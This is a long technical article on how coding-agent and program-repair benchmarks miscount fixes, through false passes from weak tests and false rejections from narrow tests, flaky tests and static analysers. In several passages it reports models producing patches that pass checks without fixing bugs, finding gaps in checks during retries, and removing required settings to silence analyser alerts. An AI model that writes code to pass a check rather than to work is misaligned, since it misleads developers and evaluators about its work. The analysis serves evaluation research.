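| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | new system | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's count fell from 55 to 18 because some of the tests checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. Newer evaluations have had similar errors. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a later audit of SWE-bench Verified changed the outcome for 79 patches just by correcting the software that reads the test logs.

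Even with proper tests, GenProg had a correct patch for only 2 of the 18 bugs it seemed to fix. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of its 110 passing patches were equivalent to a single deletion or to inserting one statement that returns or exits early. Some of these patches removed useful features, and others introduced security vulnerabilities. Kali, which only removes functionality, did at least as well as the other three systems at producing both passing and correct patches, so their pass rates were very poor evidence that they could write a repair.

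Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on those bugs, but it produced no patches. The better tests stopped the false passes, but GenProg still couldn't find correct fixes, probably because they were outside the set of edits it could make.

### Overfitting to a test suite

A patch overfits a test suite if it passes the tests that guided the repair but doesn't do what the developers intended on other inputs. Suppose that a repair system for the file server has two tests. One uploads `cat.png` and looks for it in `www`, and the other uploads `../server.js` and checks that the server's own code hasn't changed. This line, added at the top of `uploadFile`, passes both:

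```
if (fileName === "../server.js") return;
```

An attacker can still overwrite any other file. Most overfitting is less blatant, but it happens for the same reason. The tests specify the right behaviour on only a few inputs, and a system that searches for any patch that passes them does not favour patches that also work on other inputs.

Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, measured overfitting with tests that the repair systems had not used. They ran four systems on 357 Java bugs from Defects4J, and at least one system produced a passing patch for 106 of them. For 71 of those bugs, they could generate a thorough second test suite, averaging 1,194 tests. The share of patches that passed every test in the second suite was 46.1% for SimFix, 24.3% for GenProg, 19.5% for TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) and 13.8% for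 Par.

The average patch still passed about 96% of the new tests, but the unpatched programs passed 98.3%. A bug usually affects a small part of a program, so a bad patch can easily break more than it repairs. When Motwani and colleagues compared each faulty program with the best patch each system had written for it, 28.5% of the patches made the program fail more tests than before.

Generated tests like these normally use the developer's version as the standard, so a few of the failing patches may have been correct fixes that behaved differently. That probably doesn't explain failure rates of 54% to 86%, but the rates aren't an exact measure of how many patches were wrong.

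Motwani and colleagues reran the repair systems with test suites of different sizes and found that larger suites led to better patches, but the effect was extremely small. Suites that ran more of the code were associated with slightly worse patches.

### How PatchDiff compares two patches

A system working on SWE-bench doesn't see the tests that will grade it, so it can't fit a patch to them as GenProg did. But a wrong patch may still pass if the tests miss the mistake. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu looked for such patches among 877 that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The 877 patches came from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

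They first ran each project's full set of developer tests, except those that checked coding conventions or gave inconsistent results. This caught 68 patches (7.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

To find mistakes that no developer had tested for, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which tries to write a test that separates a patch from the reference fix. It works as follows:

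1. It skips any patch that is the same as the reference fix apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records which function calls lead to code that either patch changed. From these it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the relevant code and examples of how the tests reach the change. The model has to write a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. PatchDiff asks for ten answers, and lets the model repair tests that fail on both versions.
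4. It discards tests that exercise other functions, then runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions. It keeps a test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user who created the point (1, 2) with the setting `evaluate=False`, which tells SymPy not to simplify expressions, got an error saying that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed. In that mode, the function `im(a)`, which should give the imaginary part of a coordinate, returned an unsimplified expression. Python treated the expression as true even if its value was zero. Rewritten as loops, the three versions of the check are:

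```
# original code
for a in coords:
    if a.is_number and im(a):
        raise ValueError(...)

# reference fix: ask whether the imaginary part is non-zero
for a in coords:
    if a.is_number and im(a).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError(...)

# CodeStory's patch: skip the check when evaluate is off
if evaluate:
    for a in coords:
        if a.is_number and im(a):
            raise ValueError(...)
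```

CodeStory's patch removes the unwanted error and passes the benchmark's tests, but it also removes the error when a coordinate really is imaginary. PatchDiff found this by generating a test that creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. CodeStory's patch allows this point, while the reference fix raises the error.

### How many of the differences are mistakes

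PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developer tests had missed 215 of these. However, a difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wang, Pradel and Liu read a sample of 77:

| Judgment | Patches | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but damaged something else, as CodeStory's did. Six fixed the issue for only some inputs. The uncertain patches mostly differed from the reference fix in ways the issue didn't address. For example, one patch lets users save a Matplotlib figure, but the figure has no canvas when they load it again. The reference fix keeps the canvas available.

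The paper gives two figures for how much false passes inflate the agents' scores, 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the introduction and results. The arithmetic supports 6.4. If 28.6% of all 260 divergent patches are wrong, that is about 74 patches. Another 23 failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff detected no difference, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877 patches. The agents passed 58.5% of issues on average, and 11% of that is 6.4 points.

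The difference between 6.2 and 6.4 is small compared with the uncertainty in the sample. With only 77 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the inflation is about 5 to 8 points, assuming every uncertain patch is correct. If every uncertain patch were wrong, the inflation would be about 18 points. Neither estimate includes wrong patches that both methods missed.

### Stronger tests for newer agents

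*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found more false passes among 11,041 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote additional tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for the issue and for code near the reference fix that the existing tests didn't reach. Then it wrote deliberately faulty versions of the reference fix that still passed the original tests, and added tests to catch those not yet caught.

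The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the average agent lost 14.6 points. The share of false passes varied enough between agents to change the ranking.

In one issue, Django, a web framework, had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference fix converts the password with `str()`. The original test used only the password `'secret'`, which is already a string. Twenty-five patches omitted the conversion and passed the test, although they fail if the password is a number.

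A stronger test can also be wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their tests by hand and found that, for 53 of the 500 issues, some tests required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 issues still gives 1,683 rejected patches and an average loss of 11.2 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

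*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked a sample of these labels for Django issues. Of 60 patches that the new tests had rejected, 8 were correct, mostly because a test required a detail such as a particular helper name or message. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, 3 were wrong because they failed on inputs that no test covered. If the error rate among the 60 held for all 2,184 rejected patches, about 17% of the original 11,041 would be false passes that the new tests caught, not counting any they missed. This estimate is rough because it extends a small sample from one project to the whole benchmark.

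The number of false passes researchers find depends heavily on the tests they add. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejects only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that 99% of the passing patches were correct.

### What makes an analyser's alert disappear

Static analysis gives an evaluator less evidence that a fix is correct than tests do. Berabi and colleagues audited human commits that had made an alert disappear and found that good fixes were rare for data-flow security alerts but more common for simpler ones. Each row of the table covers 50 commits.

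| Category of alert | Good fix | Code deleted or refactored | Accidental fix | Imprecise analysis | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as missing tags | 38% | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong values and unreleased resources | 26% | 56% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Mismatches between functions | 36% | 32% | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| Security, misused functions and settings | 18% | 70% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Security, data flow | 4% | 78% | 8% | 10% | 0% |

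These figures come from human commits, so they are not error rates for model-written patches. The samples are also small. The 4% for data-flow alerts is two commits out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%.

The audit does show that many kinds of change can satisfy an analyser. Some developers had made the faulty code unreachable while working on something else, which Berabi and colleagues count as an accidental fix. In other cases, the original alert had been false, or the analyser no longer detected a problem that was still there. Both kinds of analyser error were most common for data-flow alerts, which require following a value through several functions.

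An evaluator could measure false passes directly by applying the same procedure to a model's output, drawing 50 passing patches from each category and reading them. Without such an audit, nobody knows how much of the 61-point gap between Pass@5 and ExactMatch@5 on data-flow alerts consists of wrong patches. The fine-tuned models may delete code much less often than the commits suggest, because Berabi and colleagues trained them only on fixes that people had approved.

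### Patches that stop a known exploit

Security researchers often have an input that demonstrates the vulnerability, so they can test whether a patch stops the attack. Results vary widely, but in every case a substantial share of the patches that stopped the attack were wrong.

The most extreme figures come from Meta's case study for AutoPatchBench, which used 113 crashes in C and C++ programs. The repair system could see whether its patch compiled and whether the original input still crashed the program. Meta then applied ten minutes of fuzzing and a differential test, which compares the program's internal values with those under the reference fix. Security experts read the patches that survived fuzzing. With the model Llama 4 Maverick, the numbers were:

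| Stage | Patches left | Share of the 113 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and no longer crashes on the original input | 73 | 65% |
| Survives fuzzing | 44 | 39% |
| Passes the differential test | 12 | 11% |
| Experts judge it correct | 5 | 4% |

The simplest check thus gave a pass rate of 65%, although only about 4% of the crashes had a correct fix. The strictest automatic check didn't reject any patch that the experts had accepted, but its pass rate was still more than twice the experts' figure.

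This system had to change one of the functions that were running when the program crashed, even if the bad value came from elsewhere, so it often could not write a proper fix. Meta describes it as a basic baseline. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to what better systems can do, but the comparison between the checks is still useful.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested three more capable systems on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects. Each system was run with two models and made five attempts per vulnerability with each model, for a total of 6,270 attempts. In 2,952 of these, the patch stopped the exploit and passed the project's existing tests. But 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed the new tests that the project's developers had written for their own fix. The failure rate ranged from 32.3% to 49.8% across the combinations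 of system and model.

The developers' new tests are stricter because they check what the program does with the dangerous input, not just whether it crashes. One vulnerability was in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on certain mixtures of types because it treated a non-text value as text. A generated patch made the function throw an error unless both arguments were text. This stopped the crash and passed the old tests. But PHP is supposed to accept mixtures, so the patch failed the developers' new test, which checks that `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten numbers counting down from 9.9.

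Yu, Shi and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests. They judged 74% equivalent to the developer's fix and another 16% correct but slower or less clear. The other 172 were wrong and used ad hoc methods to get around a check in the program. Together with the 1,250 patches that failed the new tests, that makes 1,422 false passes, or 48% of the patches that had passed the basic check. The true share may be somewhat lower, since some of the new tests require an exact error message or output that a correct fix might not produce.

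*PatchBench* also compared basic and fuller checks and found a similar difference. Checking only the original exploit multiplied the measured success rate by 1.83 on average, which implies that about 45% of the apparent successes failed the fuller check.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reviewed the results and ran two simpler agents for comparison. Of the patches that passed all automatic validation, 20 of 53 (38%) were wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 (46%) for the other. One patch prevented a crash in image-processing code but produced the wrong colours along the edges of the picture.

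The competing systems mostly had lower rates of wrong patches than the two simpler agents. *ATLANTIS* (2025), one team's account of its own system, reports that the system submitted patches it considered plausible for 42 vulnerabilities in the final. The organisers inspected them by hand and awarded points for 31. If the other 11 were all wrong, the share of false passes was 26%.

A patch can also pass a replay because the replay itself didn't work. If the patched program fails to build or the test times out, the attack doesn't succeed, but that doesn't show whether the vulnerability is gone. *P2Patch* therefore distinguishes three outcomes (the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive) and doesn't count an inconclusive run as a successful fix.

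*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes replays, existing tests and fuzzing as "complete but not sound", meaning they accept the correct patches but also some wrong ones. If that is right, a pass rate based on them is an upper bound on the true rate, though often a very loose one.

### Why more attempts produce more false passes

A repair system that may try again will eventually get past a weak check on some issues that it can't solve. Suppose that each attempt has a probability c of producing a correct patch that passes and a probability w of producing a wrong patch that passes. If attempts are independent and the system stops at the first patch that passes, the probability that it delivers a wrong patch within k attempts is

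```
w / (c + w) · [ 1 − (1 − c − w)ᵏ ]
```

For example, take 100 issues. On 50 easy ones, an attempt produces a correct patch half of the time. On 50 hard ones, the system never produces a correct patch. On both kinds, 5% of attempts produce a wrong patch that passes. The expected results are:

| Attempts allowed | Issues with a passing patch | Delivered patch is correct | Delivered patch is wrong | Wrong share of delivered patches |
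|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 17% |
| 5 | 60.4 | 44.6 | 15.8 | 26% |
| 20 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 45% |

The system solves nearly all the easy issues within five attempts, so most later attempts go to the hard ones, where only a wrong patch can pass. Going from 5 attempts to 20 therefore raises the pass rate by almost 22 points but adds less than one correct fix, even though the quality of the model and the check doesn't change.

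The results of Yu, Shi and colleagues follow this pattern. Over single attempts, 47.1% of patches passed the basic check and 27.1% also passed the developers' new tests, a gap of 20 points. The six combinations of system and model made a total of 30 attempts at each vulnerability. If a vulnerability counts as fixed when any of its 30 attempts passes, the success rate is 93.3% with the basic check and 65.1% with the new tests. The gap grows to 28.2 points, which is the share of vulnerabilities for which at least one patch passed the basic check but none passed the new tests.

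Real attempts aren't independent, because a system usually sees why the last one failed. This can help it find a correct fix, but it can also help it find a gap in the check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment on 449 programming tasks in which models revised their patches after seeing the results of generated tests. The researchers then graded the passing patches with hidden tests:

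| Model | Passing before revision | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passing after revision | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the number of patches that passed the check by 22 for each model. Claude's net gain was 8 patches that also passed the hidden tests and 14 that failed them, and GPT-4o's was 9 and 13. Around 60% of the apparent improvement came from patches that failed the hidden tests.

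Similarly, Meta noticed on AutoPatchBench that Llama 4 Maverick more often stopped a crash without really fixing the bug when it had to retry within the same conversation. About 60% of its 73 patches came on the first attempt, and allowing up to ten retries kept raising the number that stopped the crash. Meta suggests letting a model answer that it can't fix the problem, though this might lower the success rate. Training a model to pass an imperfect check can have the same effect as retrying, since it rewards wrong patches that pass as much as correct ones.

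A larger search can reduce the number of correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an analysis of SPR and Prophet, two repair systems that predate language models. These systems could generate orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct ones. When the researchers allowed more kinds of edit, the systems sometimes found a wrong patch that passed and stopped before reaching the correct one.

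## Correct fixes that the check rejects

The pass rate is an upper bound on the share of fixes that are correct, as long as false rejections don't outnumber false passes. Researchers rarely read failed patches, so most of the evidence on false rejections comes from people who examined a benchmark's tasks and tests to judge whether a correct fix could fail.

### Narrow and wide tests

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. In February it published an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

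The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems:

- Narrow tests (35.5%) enforce details of the implementation, so they fail many patches that work.
- Wide tests (18.8%) check for functionality that the description doesn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

One of the narrow tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. A user wanted it to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` would appear in the diagram as a string. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it:

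```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. If a patch reads the type hints correctly but puts the code in a function with another name, Python can't load the file, and every test in it fails before it checks any diagrams.

The example of wide tests comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out, for instance in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The task describes only this bug. The developers' pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root but failed the tests for the other two issues.

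Whether that is a false rejection depends on what "the issue" means. The patch is correct given what the model was told, but it doesn't cover everything the developers wanted from the pull request. It is fairer to judge the patch by what the model was told.

The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, or 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. The tests for those 362 must accept at least one fix, since o3 usually passed them, but they may still reject other correct fixes.

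### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Alongside the first audit, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI audited the new benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review of each of the 286 tasks by five engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has retracted its recommendation.

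Unlike the 59.4% in the first audit, these percentages are shares of the whole benchmark. They could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The flaws fall into four types:

| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (previously "narrow") | The tests enforce details that the task doesn't specify | Correct fixes fail |
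| Underspecified prompts (previously "wide tests") | The tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct fixes fail |
| Misleading prompt | The description contradicts the tests or suggests the wrong behaviour | Correct fixes fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the feature | Incomplete fixes pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions called for one space, while the hidden test required two. A model that followed the instructions would fail.

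Low-coverage tests can accept wrong fixes, but they don't cause correct ones to fail, so the 30% is not a rate of false rejection. Low coverage was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves roughly 23% to 25% of tasks where a correct fix might fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of 100 random tasks in which lenient tests were the most common problem.

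Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, although by the engineers' count only 65.9% of the tasks were unbroken, so the best model must have passed at least 14% of the tasks despite their flaws. It may have done so because the tests were lenient, because it guessed the missing detail, or because it had seen the fix.

### Why the estimates differ so much

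A small check in METR's study of maintainers' decisions seems to contradict OpenAI. To test its assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, METR had them look at 31 failing patches for 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that failed the tests but that the maintainers considered valid.

With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval for METR's 3.7% runs from about 0.1% to 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. But 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% could both be accurate, because they measure different things. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. Its reviewers also considered whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR counted cases in which they had. A narrow test rejects no correct fix if every patch it is run on is wrong, or if the model happens to choose the name the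 test requires. Maintainers also judge validity strictly, even for human patches.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*) examined all 500 problems, as well as actual patches. They gave two language models each problem's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the problem only if both models answered no. On problems whose tests were already known to be fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of those with unfair tests and 4% of those with fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%. In one of them, Django's date widget crashed when a user entered a very large year. The test requires the widget to return exactly `"0-0-0"`, a value that does not appear in the description.

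They then had a model loosen the tests' unfair requirements. The loosened tests still had to fail the unfixed program and pass the reference fix. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, all from the 30 best public submissions, and 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

Some of those patches are probably wrong, since a looser test also lets more bad patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five problems. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of correct patches.

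The table lists these results alongside those of OpenAI's original 2024 screening of SWE-bench, which *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites for the high rate of doubtful tests it found.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Problems from the original SWE-bench | Tests that may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Material flaws in the tests or description | 59.4% |
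| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified | Tests that some reasonable correct fix would fail | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 2,186 failed patches on flagged problems | Patches that pass loosened tests | 61% |
| METR | 27 issues with failed patches | Issues where maintainers found a rejected patch valid | 3.7% |

Epoch AI earlier put the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. That estimate now looks too low, unless it refers only to problems where almost no correct fix can pass the check.

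### Safeguards that an analyser doesn't recognise

As with patch (c), an analyser may reject a correct fix if its rules don't cover the safeguard. Suppose that a developer repairs the file server with a small function of their own:

```
function lastPart(name) {
  const parts = name.split("/");
  return parts[parts.length - 1];
}
fileName = lastPart(fileName);
```

On a Linux server, this turns `../server.js` into `server.js`, as `path.basename` does. But an analyser without a rule for this way of removing folders will still report a path traversal. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), which searched GitHub for such flaws, notes that developers fix the same vulnerability in different ways and writing analyser rules for all of them is tedious and full of corner cases.

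Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, show how often this mechanism causes false alarms in Java. They read 500 false alarms from CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, with 50 from each of ten kinds of alert. In 36.6% of cases, CodeQL had missed a safeguard or some other constraint that made the code safe. Among the 50 alerts about file paths, explicit validation or sanitisation was the main reason in 24. One of these was in Apache Jena, a database program that deletes a folder named in a web request. Before deleting anything, the program looks the name up in a list of registered datasets, builds the path under a fixed root folder, and checks that the result isn't a symbolic link, so an attacker can't choose an arbitrary folder.

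Some fixes don't change how data flows. For example, a developer might add a permission check so that only administrators can use a feature. Sajadi and colleagues found a file operation in Apache Kylin protected this way, but CodeQL still reported it because its rule for file paths doesn't account for who is allowed to send the request.

A fix can also remove the old alert but fail the check because it triggers a spurious new one. Patch (c) for the file server rejects any path outside `www`, and a careful developer might also log the rejected name. That would write user input to a log file, which CodeQL can report as log injection. Log injection accounted for about 60% of the false alarms from the ten kinds of alert that Sajadi and colleagues studied, though such a report is sometimes justified because an attacker may be able to forge log entries.

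### How often analysers reject good code

These studies explain false alarms, but they don't give the share of correct patches that an analyser rejects. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They ran seven agent systems on Python security tasks and found 252 results that passed the functional checks but that an analyser or a scoring rule based on code patterns flagged as insecure. When they read these results, they confirmed a weakness in 170. The other 82, about a third, were false alarms.

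That third is a share of the flagged results, not of the correct ones. The rate of false rejection needs the number of correct programs as its denominator. It can be worked out from the results of Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They had three language models write Python programs for three benchmarks, then compared the alerts from two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with a separate judgment of whether each working program was secure. For the strongest of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the numbers come to approximately:

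| Benchmark | Working and secure programs | Of these, flagged by an analyser |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 132 | 3 (2%) |
| BaxBench | 98 | 35 (36%) |
| RiskyPy | 115 | 99 (86%) |

The rate of false rejection depends almost entirely on the tasks. RiskyPy's designers kept only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a model's solution, so 86% is close to a worst case. A language model also classified the programs as secure or insecure, and its labels matched those of each of two human experts only 72% to 74% of the time. The programs are new code rather than patches, and a repair check would reject a patch only if the original alert remained or a new one appeared. Still, an analyser's rate of false rejection on one kind of issue is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

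BaxBench tasks require a web server to accept connections from any network address, because otherwise the tests can't reach it. Semgrep has a rule against that setting, so no program can pass both the tests and the Semgrep check. When Lunghi and colleagues showed models the alert while the models were writing code, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions were to put the task first. A repair system that retries until the alerts disappear could break a correct program in the same way.

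### Flaky tests and broken environments

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program, can also reject a correct fix. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) points out that if such a test normally passes but fails when an evaluator checks a patch, the patch appears to have broken something. A flaky test for the bug itself may also pass by luck, which makes a wrong patch look correct.

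If each of m tests fails by chance with probability f, independently of the others, a correct patch passes them all with probability

```
(1 − f)ᵐ
```

The median problem in SWE-bench has 52 tests. If each test fails spuriously once in a thousand runs, the benchmark rejects about 5% of correct patches.

*FlakiMe* (2019) measured the effect by making tests fail at random while the repair system ARJA was running. With 18 flaky tests that each fail 5% of the time, the formula predicts that 40% of valid patches should survive. On one bug with that many flaky tests, the median number of patches fell from 36 to 12, which is close to the prediction. On another bug with only four flaky tests, it fell from 115 to 19, a much larger drop than the formula predicts. ARJA builds new patches from earlier ones that did well, so a random failure can also prevent it from generating later patches.

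Sometimes the program or its tests don't run properly. Epoch AI's 16 excluded problems mostly involve tests that need network access or incompatible software versions. *Veritas* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten tests meant to accept any working implementation. In the study's own environment, the reference fix failed to get full marks on 4 of 113 tasks, and its result varied between runs on another 3.

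*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found many more problems of this kind in SWE-bench Pro. It repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and in 247 of those the main defect was in the grading software or the environment. In 16 tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file, so one unrelated or flaky failure in that file would cause a correct patch to be rejected. Another task needed a program that wasn't installed, so its test skipped itself, and the grading software counted the skip as a failure. In another 141 tasks, the main defect was requirements that the description didn't state.

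When a check rejects a correct fix, evaluators can easily blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for a set of coding tasks, of which 24 rejected good work and 2 accepted bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### When false rejections outweigh false passes

Let q be the share of issues for which a system writes a correct patch. Let r be the share of correct patches that the check rejects, and a the share of wrong patches that it accepts. With one patch per issue,

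```
pass rate = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

pass rate < q   if and only if   q > a / (a + r)
```

Even when a check's error rates are fixed, the pass rate can be an upper bound on the share of correct patches for a weak system but not for a strong one. The strong system writes more correct patches that the check might wrongly reject, and fewer incorrect ones that it might wrongly accept.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, has estimated both error rates for SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge the patches. The benchmark's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. With those rates, the upper bound fails for any system whose true rate is above 26%:

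| True rate | Points lost to false rejections | Points gained from false passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 6.8 | 22.0% |
| 50% | 12.0 | 4.3 | 42.3% |
| 80% | 19.2 | 1.7 | 62.5% |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Datacurve has a commercial interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark, and 30 tasks is a small sample. The error rates also can't be the same for every system. If the tests rejected 24% of every system's correct patches, a perfect system would score only 76%, but the best reported score was 80.3%.

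On SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate is probably still an upper bound on the true rate of correct fixes. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were correct, the median submission among the top 30 would gain 45 problems, or 9 points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the top 30 agents' scores by 11 to 15 points on average. False passes therefore seem to outnumber false rejections slightly, and the true rate may be only a few points below the pass rate, even though both kinds of error are common.

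The balance is likely to shift as systems improve, because the problems they still fail are increasingly ones with unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged unfair tests in 85% of the problems that no top submission solved, but in only 5% of those that at least 90% of top submissions solved. On average, the top submissions solved 31% of the flagged problems and 88% of the rest. The flagged problems make up 23% of the benchmark but account for over 60% of the top submissions' failures.

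Narrow tests increase the share of correct fixes that the check rejects. Vague issue descriptions also increase this share, because they leave several reasonable ways to resolve the issue and the tests usually accept only one. Checking a fix by replaying a crash rejects very few correct fixes.

The pass rate also limits how much false rejections can matter, since they can't outnumber the failures. After Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, the best system passed 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so its true rate on those tasks can be at most 0.6 points higher.

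## Creative and canonical fixes

Most of the gap between the pass rate and the exact-match rate comes from patches that pass the check but don't look like the reference fix. Berabi and colleagues say that reporting both metrics shows a trade-off between "creativeness" and "canonicalization". They don't define either word, but presumably a canonical fix is written the way developers usually write it, and a creative fix is written some other way. A creative fix in this sense may still be wrong.

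### Three ways to fix a null dereference

In Java, a variable that should refer to an object can instead hold `null`, meaning no object. A program that calls a method on `null` crashes, and programmers call this error a null dereference. Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Getafix*, describe a system at Facebook that learned from past fixes how to repair such errors. They show three fixes that Getafix suggested and Facebook's developers accepted. In simplified form, the three approaches are:

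```
// the fault: view may be null
view.refresh();

// 1. extend a condition that the code already has
if (visible && view != null) { view.refresh(); } else { showPlaceholder(); }

// 2. return early
if (view == null) return;
view.refresh();

// 3. use a conditional expression
Panel panel = (view != null) ? view.getPanel() : null;
if (panel != null) { panel.refresh(); }
```

All three prevent the crash, but they do different things when `view` is `null`. Fix 1 shows a placeholder, fix 2 skips the rest of the function, and fix 3 continues to the next line. The right choice depends on the surrounding code. A developer who is sure that `view` can never be `null` might instead add an assertion to give the analyser that information without changing anything else.

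Bader and colleagues compared Getafix's suggestions with the developers' own fixes, ignoring only empty lines. The results for four of their six kinds of warning were:

| Warning | Fixes | First suggestion matches | One of five matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereference | 804 | 12% | 19% |
| Unclear operator precedence | 49 | 12% | 61% |
| Objects compared by reference | 79 | 28% | 67% |
| Needless object for a simple value | 260 | 91% | 92% |

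The last warning concerns code such as `new Integer(key)`, which developers nearly always replace with `Integer.valueOf(key)`. Because there is essentially one way to write this fix, a system that has learned the pattern will match the developer's fix. Null dereferences have many possible fixes, and some include text that nobody could predict. Getafix failed to match one fix because the developer had written a custom error message. An exact-match rate therefore depends on how much developers agree as well as on how good the system is.

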